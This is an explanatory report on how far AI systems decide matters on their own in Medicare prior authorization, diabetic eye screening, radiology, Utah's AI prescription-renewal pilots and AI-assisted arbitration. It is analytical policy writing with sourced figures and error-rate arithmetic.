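The most closely documented case is a pilot in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly and has rarely asked for prior authorization. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the six-year Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) on January 1, 2026. It applies to 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS hired one technology company for each of six states: Cohere Health for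 Texas, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Genzeon for New Jersey, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona.

A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the regional contractors processing Medicare's bills pay or refuse according to the company's decision. The technology company therefore holds most of the real authority, although the contractors hold it formally.

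According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency aims for "'auto-approvals' of requests, wherever possible" when doctors seek approval before treatment, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. When a doctor treats first and bills afterwards, a clinician must review every claim, including those that Medicare pays.

Medicare's WISeR pilot is small so far. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, counted about 207,500 people who received one of the services the pilot covers in its six states in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of national spending on these services that year. On the day the pilot began, CMS separately cut the price of skin substitutes, a change it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Any estimate of what AI review has saved will have to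 subtract the effect of that price cut.

### What a denial is worth to the vendor

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from the service's average cost in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality. The American Hospital Association put the percentage at 10–20% in a letter, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association.

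If a procedure costs $5,000 and the company's share is 15%, the company earns $750 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval, ignoring the discount. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records and found in them that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. The worst-scoring company would still earn at least $675 for that denial.

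CMS has stronger safeguards than the score. A company earns nothing if a denial is reversed when the doctor resubmits the request or wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each review. What a company earns from wrong denials therefore depends on how often doctors fight them. If nine in ten are reversed, the company earns an average of $75 for each wrong denial, which may not cover the extra reviews. If half the doctors give up, the average is $375. CMS can also end the contract of a company that makes too many mistakes.

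Doctors and patients can formally appeal only a denied claim, so someone whose request has failed must either keep resubmitting it or go ahead with the treatment and risk being left with the bill.

### The first year's figures

In Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. About 58% of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were therefore approved later. Override rates might help predict when a company could safely get more authority, but the 58% may overstate how often physicians overrode the system, because failing to approve a request is not the same as recommending a denial, and some doctors may have supplied missing documents between the two decisions.

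Private Medicare Advantage plans, which critics often use as a comparison for the 84% approval rate, approved more than 92% of requests at least in part in 2024. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so even careful reviewers would probably approve a smaller share of those requests. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS center responsible for the pilot, said he expected some difference, particularly at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, said most approved requests got an answer the same day.

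Oklahoma's figure comes closest to an autonomy share, but it has been reported in two ways. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told Think Global Health, an online magazine, that Humata approves 88% of requests immediately, while a physician and a nurse review the other 12%. KFF Health News reported him as saying there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval, which would be a smaller share of all requests. If the data supported approval in 84% of requests, the final approval rate in Texas, Humata would approve about 74% of all requests immediately (88% of 84%). Either way, software in Oklahoma seems to settle most requests without a person.

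In Washington State, by contrast, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF, and two companies together issued more than 20,000 denials in that time. These figures measure different things, and the states differ somewhat in their coverage rules and patients. Still, differences in patients alone can't easily explain a range from 88% approved at once to fewer than half approved at all. How a company sets up its software and reviewers probably matters a great deal.

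About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request until the work was finished. It called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Innovaccer could not have denied every request instead, since each denial would have needed a clinician.

### Delays, and denials that misread the file

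CMS expects an answer within about three days. The most detailed figures on delay come from a critic, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. Her office's April 2026 report, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, draws on a survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association, whose members lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. According to the report, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks, though it is inconsistent about whether that is the time to approval or to the procedure itself. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections.

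CMS's own letters to the companies support much of this, although they don't measure harm to patients. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from early 2026 that EFF's lawsuit made public in October. On February 6 CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. It told Zyter that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, and Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions. Innovaccer missed both the January 5 deadline for opening its online portal and the extended deadline of February 5. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start.

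Most of these failures came from portals, paperwork and a launch six months after the announcement, and would have happened with human reviewers too. A few complaints are about judgment. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company then denied a spinal procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. Friese said he had not heard of any AI "hallucinations", meaning invented or garbled information.

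Nobody outside the companies can tell whether software made these errors. But a clinician is supposed to have reviewed both denials, so the clinician either made the mistake or did not check the software's reading against the file. The second would be nominal review, as in the Cigna case. An anonymous engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that the AI does little that older text-analysis software didn't do, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. This account conflicts with the process GAO described.

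CMS could answer much of this question by publishing its approvals, denials, appeals and reversals. DelBene's letter said that CMS had released no comprehensive data, and asked for those figures for each state by July 15.

The table gives approvals and denials separate delegation levels, because a single level would be wrong for nearly all of these systems.

| System | Approvals | Denials |
|---|---|---|
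| Fixed billing rules in health insurance | 3 | 4 for lapsed cover, duplicates and similar grounds |
| Lemonade's claims software | 3 for about a third of claims in 2020 | 2 at most, by the company's account |
| Colossus | 2, with the software proposing the amount | Not its task, though a low amount is a partial denial |
| Cigna's PxDx | 3 for claims that matched the list | 2 on paper, about 4 if the reported times are right |
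| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Disputed | 1 or 2 according to the company, higher according to the plaintiffs |
| WISeR, requests in advance | 3 in Oklahoma, probably similar elsewhere | 2 on paper |
| WISeR, claims after treatment | 2 | 2 on paper |

### Whether the pilot lasts

GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress as a rule before starting it, which gave opponents a quick route to a repeal vote. Senate Republicans defeated the repeal on July 16 in a 46 to 50 vote along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In the House, however, the Republican-led Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill in June that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress kept the program running under a temporary spending law that expires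 on December 11, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

CMS has also planned to exempt doctors from July 2026 if at least 90% of their requests succeed. If the exemption works as designed, it will remove the easiest requests from the pool. The share that software approves on its own would then fall even if the software and the rules stayed the same, so anyone tracking AI's role in the program would need to correct for the exemption.

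Adding services to the list would increase the number of decisions. A June 2025 CMS planning document obtained by EFF lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions. Sutton told KFF Health News that the agency is not currently considering changes to the list.

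## Where does AI already make medical decisions?

The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. AI systems that decide a medical question on their own are much rarer. The one with the longest record in the United States checks people with diabetes for eye damage, and clinics have been allowed to use it without an eye doctor since 2018.

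### An eye exam with no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, so people with diabetes need an eye check every year or two, but many don't get one. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary doctor's office do the check. An assistant with a few hours' training photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back in 12 months.

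The trial that persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, appeared in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), by Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites, and had usable results for 819. For comparison, specialists graded a more thorough set of images of the same eyes. The software caught 87.2% of the people who had more than mild disease, against a preset target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a preset target of 82.5%.

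Just under a quarter of the participants had the disease, so about 240 of every 1,000 such patients would have it. The software would catch 209 of them and miss 31, and it would also send 71 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist would soon correct those 71 mistakes, but nobody would recheck the 720 all-clears until the next year's photographs. An all-clear is therefore close to delegation level 4, and the patient bears the consequences of a mistake. The arrangement is still defensible, because many of these patients would otherwise get no eye exam.

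The FDA authorized the system in April 2018, and a billing code for autonomous retinal exams took effect in January 2021, but doctors rarely used it. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims for these exams in a large claims database covering 2018 to mid-2023. Even if the database captured only one claim in ten, clinics billed for about 150,000 exams in the two and a half years after the code took effect. Examining each of the roughly 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes once every two years would have required more than 35 million exams over that period.

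The slow adoption is probably due to money, not accuracy or permission. A clinic has to buy a camera and find staff time, Medicare pays roughly $40 to $50 per exam, and the savings from preventing blindness go mostly to others. The AI exam does reach patients who would never make a separate trip to an eye doctor. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf et al., 2024), all of the young people offered the AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. More recent claims data may show faster growth, but five years after regulators permitted the AI exam, it was still far from accounting for most diabetic eye exams.

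### Radiology: many devices, few decisions

Radiology has far more AI products, but they have much less authority. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all the radiology devices mark, measure or sort images for a radiologist, who still writes the report. (Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon outperform radiologists is discussed later.)

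The best recent evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks visible to them. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. False alarms hardly rose, whereas older detection software had increased them sharply.

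Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, so detecting more is not automatically good. A better test is how many cancers surface between screening rounds, since those are often ones that screening missed. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse.

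In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The software decided only whether a mammogram got a second reading, and most did not. Guided cervical smear machines similarly decide how much of each smear a person examines.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with two radiologists at the first reading of mammograms from 55,581 women. The radiologists found 250 cancers and the AI found 246, though a human panel still decided whom to recall. This suggests that the best software is about as capable as radiologists at the first reading. But US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so AI is not yet permitted to read them alone there.

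In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays with no abnormality without a radiologist and leaves all others to one. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark, of which 429 were normal. The program cleared 120 of the normal X-rays with high confidence and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one critical case. The radiologists' original reports had missed many more abnormalities.

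A hospital that used the program this way would have an autonomy share of 130 out of 1,529, or about 8.5%. The program could clear more X-rays only by missing more abnormal ones, so its makers accepted a small share of the work to limit misses. It detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, and the 10 it missed made up about 1 in 13 of those it cleared.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make treatment decisions. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for individual companies. A waiver lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would use AI to renew prescriptions under such a waiver (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication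 Renewals*, 2026).

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software checks her prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has new side effects, allergies or illnesses. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise it sends the request to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The service costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a post on a physician's blog.

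Doctronic gains authority in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which took effect in October 2025 despite being titled a draft, originally set the stages by number of patients. Legion Health has a similar agreement for maintenance psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and Nolla Health joined in the fall of 2026 with first-time prescriptions for acne.

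| Pilot | Physician reviews each prescription before it goes out | Physician reviews each one afterward | Sampling after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion, psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
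| Nolla, acne drugs applied to the skin | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample each week |

The pilot's first stage is at delegation level 2. The pilot moves to level 3 once prescriptions go out before anyone has looked at them, even if a physician reads every file that evening.

Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The software must also hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

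Doctronic's safety protocol lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but sets no required level for any of these measures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate to advance, so officials may have set a figure for Doctronic elsewhere.

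The same FAQ describes the change to 250 prescriptions per medication group. Doctronic's drug list uses nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If those are the groups, phase one now requires 2,250 prescriptions in total. Blood pressure drugs could reach 250 fairly soon, but glaucoma drops might not reach it within the three years the law allows for a pilot.

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to continue it. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November.

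According to the FAQ, every refill carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In phases two and three, the physician will keep formal authority over prescriptions that go out before she has seen them. In phase three, she will never see most of them.

### Doctronic's first months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

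Fierce Healthcare points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They had some incentive to agree with the product, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered.

These percentages correspond to 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician accepted about 655 and questioned 65. A second physician sided with the AI on about 43 of the 65, leaving 22 that neither physician would approve. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it excluded the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. A second physician would probably have objected to some of those too, given how often the two physicians disagreed about the other 65.

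Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have been too low to pass Legion's first test, which required more than 98%, assuming the two companies count agreement in the same way.

Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's escalations and thought the other 31% overly cautious. State officials welcomed the caution in a new system and were in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

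Reporters from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained Doctronic's data for January through September, and the radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a 72% recommendation rate unless the two figures are calculated from different totals. For example, many patients may have dropped out at the identity check, before the AI reached a recommendation. In any case, the AI renewed no prescriptions autonomously during phase one, since a physician had to approve each renewal.

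In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was a little over 2%. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were checking Doctronic's data for the state, the first review by people the company doesn't pay.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose Legion's physicians agree with the AI on every one of the first 250 requests. The AI could still have a real error rate. If that rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely:

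$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives 3/250, or 1.2%, for 250 cases and 0.3% for 1,000 cases. An error-free first phase is therefore compatible with an error rate of one in 83 renewals, and an error-free second phase with one in 333.

Legion can pass the first test with four physician disagreements in 250, since agreement is still above 98%, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%. A system that physicians would disagree with 2% of the time, just bad enough that it should fail, would pass the first test about 44% of the time. It would pass the much stricter second test less than once in a hundred tries, but by then the prescriptions have already gone to the pharmacy.

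Reviewing these samples is a reasonably good way to catch common mistakes but a poor way to catch rare, serious ones. If one renewal in 2,000 put somebody in the hospital, there would be about a 53% chance that 1,250 reviewed cases included no such renewal, so the system would probably finish both phases looking harmless. At 100,000 renewals a year, it would put about 50 people in the hospital annually. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the state would need 30,000 cases with no hospitalizations.

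Doctronic's record so far is limited evidence of safety. The company reports no adverse events, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents about three months in. But a clean record over 600 completed renewals is compatible with serious harm to one patient in 200 (by the rule of three, 3/600 = 0.5%). Physicians also approved those renewals first, so the record reflects the work of the AI and the physicians together.

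The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every error, which they can't do if the AI never collected the relevant fact. It assumes, too, that the system doesn't change. If Doctronic makes its software less cautious after phase one, the first 250 cases will have tested a version that patients no longer use.

Sources disagree about the size of the phase two review. The agreement calls for physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases. If reviewers found no errors in a sample of 100, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if they found none in 1,000.

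Phase three could do better on rare harms because it continues indefinitely. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 5–10% sample covers 5,000 to 10,000 files. If one renewal in 2,000 were dangerous, reviewers would expect to see between two and five dangerous renewals a year. Whether they noticed the danger would depend on what the files contained.

### The medical board asks for a halt

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20, before the first results came out, recommending that the state suspend the program immediately. They had heard about the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision in which someone checks for side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this check may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

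State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a physician was reviewing every refill in phase one, so the program already met the standard of care. They also said the board's role was advisory and invited it to review the pilot's data. This is a fair answer about April 2026, but the doctors' concern was the later phases, which it doesn't address. The American College of Physicians (ACP) drew the same distinction and objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

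The state made a stronger case two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney tests, her blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a hospital letter telling her to stop a drug. The memo argued that ordinary refills are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve them from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give a 30-day emergency supply based only on the pharmacy's file.

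If that is right, many human refills already get only a nominal review, and the critics are comparing the AI with a careful doctor whom many patients never see. The memo concedes that the argument is weaker for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats, because that is where a patient's record matters most. The office required Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and to record their reasons if they declined, but allowed it to serve them anyway.

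The drug list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test. This seems to conflict with part of the state's defense, which is that the list leaves out medicines that need routine lab monitoring. The memo also proposed lab checks for four other drugs that Doctronic may renew, three blood thinners and a diuretic. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and found no public evidence that the software can see lab results.

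Some of the doctors' complaints led to changes. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the memo singled out as risky, or butalbital, a headache medicine. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. Independent checking came late, though. A March article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarized in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticized the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. It also warned that automated renewals could lead to fewer checkups, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come back.

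The evidence before launch was also limited. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that officials said this analysis helped them decide to go ahead. But urgent care mostly involves new, short-lived complaints, so the match rate is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner. Medical Economics also reports that the company carries malpractice insurance covering its AI.

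Supporters can reply that going without medicine is also dangerous. The memo cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewal would get only some of those people to take their pills, and the office has so far called its evidence of benefit anecdotal.

### Where the FDA stands

The eye-screening company ran its trial to get the FDA authorization it needed, while Doctronic began with a waiver from one state. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell an Associated Press reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

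The legal question is still open. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's AI does. A state can waive only its own rules, and the Utah office's FAQ states that the pilots don't affect the FDA's jurisdiction over software and devices. The FDA could therefore change course, under this administration or the next, and stop a pilot that had met all of Utah's conditions. This makes it hard to date when AI gained permission to make these decisions, because the FDA's inaction is only a weak form of permission.

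### More pilots, and other states

In the fall of 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots that could each end with AI providing care without a person reviewing it first (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In two of them, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had begun by October 8.

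Nolla's pilot is the boldest of the three, because its AI chooses a treatment that no clinician has already prescribed for the patient. The pilot is designed to keep the dangers small. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the software uses photographs of the face and a set of medical questions to pick from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that it doesn't handle severe acne. If the AI made no errors in its first 100 patients, that would rule out only error rates above 3%. A 3% error rate would be alarming for heart drugs but is probably acceptable for acne cream.

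Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the same publication that the pilot raises basic federal questions, including whether the software is a medical device and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Utah's big hospitals seem less worried, since Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

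Several other states are moving in Utah's direction. Arizona and Texas already had programs for waiving rules when Doctronic launched, and Wyoming was preparing one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that would give AI medical services a permanent license instead of a temporary waiver. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Congress had not passed when Utah's pilot began, would let AI count as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA agreed.

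Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that forbids therapists to let AI make independent treatment decisions or talk with clients as a therapist would. The law covers only therapy, so it wouldn't block a drug refill service like Legion's. But it shows that a legislature can indefinitely delay the permission date for one kind of care while another state brings forward the date for another kind.

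## How close is AI to deciding arbitrations and court cases?

Two companies might need only each other's consent to let AI settle their dispute, whereas Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its software could take over prescription renewals. An arbitrator's power comes from the companies' contract. They choose the arbitrator and the rules, and the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce their agreement. A court system would normally need new legislation before software could rule against an unwilling party, because a judge's power comes from the state and defendants don't choose their judges.

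An arbitration provider can therefore sell AI decisions long before a court could adopt them. But both parties must agree to use the provider, and once a dispute has begun, one side often gains from delay.

### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit, opened its AI arbitrator to customers on November 3, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first AI arbitrator that a major arbitral institution had offered for deciding cases. It began with construction disputes between two parties who agree to a decision based on documents alone, without a hearing or witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

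The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and experts then labeled examples to refine it. Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number of awards at about 1,400. They think the narrow scope is sensible because these disputes are usually small and depend on familiar contracts. They also point out that few other kinds of arbitration have a comparable set of past cases decided on written submissions alone.

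A case goes through five steps under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026):

1. The claimant files and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process, and if it refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.
2. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties check the summaries and comment.
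3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias.
4. The AI analyzes the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it.

The American Arbitration Association's descriptions of its AI's role are slightly inconsistent. Its *AI Arbitrator* page calls the AI mainly an analytical and summarizing tool and says that only the human decides the case. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. The rules describe the process better, and by their description it is at delegation level 2. The autonomy share is nominally zero because a person signs every award.

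It is hard to tell how much thinking the human arbitrator does. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't know whether the arbitrator changed anything. The AAA could count the changes, but its page on the tool doesn't include a count. The $2,500 fee has to cover the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to an arbitrator charging, say, $400 an hour, it would buy about six hours. That may be plenty for a small claim over unpaid work, but it isn't much for a complicated one.

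The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 describe a fix to its software. Arbitrators had been able to go on to the award amounts before finishing the feedback they were supposed to give on the key issues. They now have to complete that step, though the software can't ensure that they do it carefully.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the human role as "central" and states that the arbitrator remains responsible for the award. The parties can correct the system's understanding of their case before anyone rules on it, a protection that ordinary arbitration rarely offers.

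### Promised savings and few known cases

The AAA promises that cases will finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. Law firms also quote a projection, which Akin's *International Arbitration* attributes to the AAA, that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 40–50%, about twice the 20–25% the AAA promises.

The second projection looks optimistic under the rules. They allow ten business days each for the response, the claimant's submission, the reply to it and the claimant's final reply, then up to five more for the arbitrator. That adds up to as many as 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for the parties' comments. A case will take 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early.

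The AAA now calls its savings figures "early results". But it was already quoting the same percentages in late 2025, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had issued no awards by March 2026. The figures must therefore have started as projections or trial results. As of early December 2026, the AAA's page still did not give the number of cases.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, blames the slow start partly on the need for both parties to agree. The $25,000 limit on claims, reported by the National Law Review, probably also contributed, because many people with claims that small don't pursue them. The AAA planned to move next into disputes between insurers and the doctors and hospitals they pay. By December it had opened the system to commercial cases, which should bring in more users.

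*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reports on a survey that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) published with Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. This may be because using AI builds trust, as the title suggests, or because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. If using AI does build trust, refusals should become rarer as more lawyers use it, but a comparison of users with non-users can't separate the two explanations, and the AAA has a product to sell. A better measure would be how often respondents in arbitration accept the AI process when a claimant proposes it, and the AAA must have that number.

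AI could also settle disputes without issuing an award. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own documents. No human arbitrator is involved and the result is not binding. But if both sides run it, get similar figures and settle, AI will have largely decided the outcome, and a count of AI-drafted awards would not include the case.

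### What happens when an arbitrator uses AI without asking

In August 2025, the sole arbitrator in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* dismissed a care provider's CAD 1,225,000 claim against a Quebec health authority because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. The parties had not agreed to an AI arbitrator, but every legal authority in his award, including a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, turned out not to exist.

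The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court rejected the argument that the award offended public policy, since an arbitrator's legal mistake isn't enough to annul one. But it accepted that the arbitrator had violated the arbitration procedure by delegating his decision-making to AI. It inferred this from the citations, without any expert evidence on whether he had used AI.

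The award failed because the only authorities supporting it were invented. The court did not hold that AI drafting by itself voids an award. It compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help as long as the reasoning is the arbitrator's own, and said that a reasoned award could survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI.

The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had decided the case and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, the court annulled an award in which a person had made the decision. An arbitrator who let a better system decide everything, and cite only real authorities, might never be caught. Invented citations will become rarer as AI improves, so annulments could fall while arbitrators delegate more.

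The AAA's system drafts the whole award, so its role is far from "peripheral", but it has two defenses that Jeanniot lacked. First, the parties agreed to the procedure, so an arbitrator who follows it can't easily be accused of departing from it. Second, the rules limit the AI and the human arbitrator to what the parties submitted, which should make an invented authority easier to spot.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case on an arbitrator's use of AI to decide a dispute, a customer of the video game company Valve alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case and had combined claims without consent. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the AI allegation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the case raised no federal question and fell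 short of the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states.

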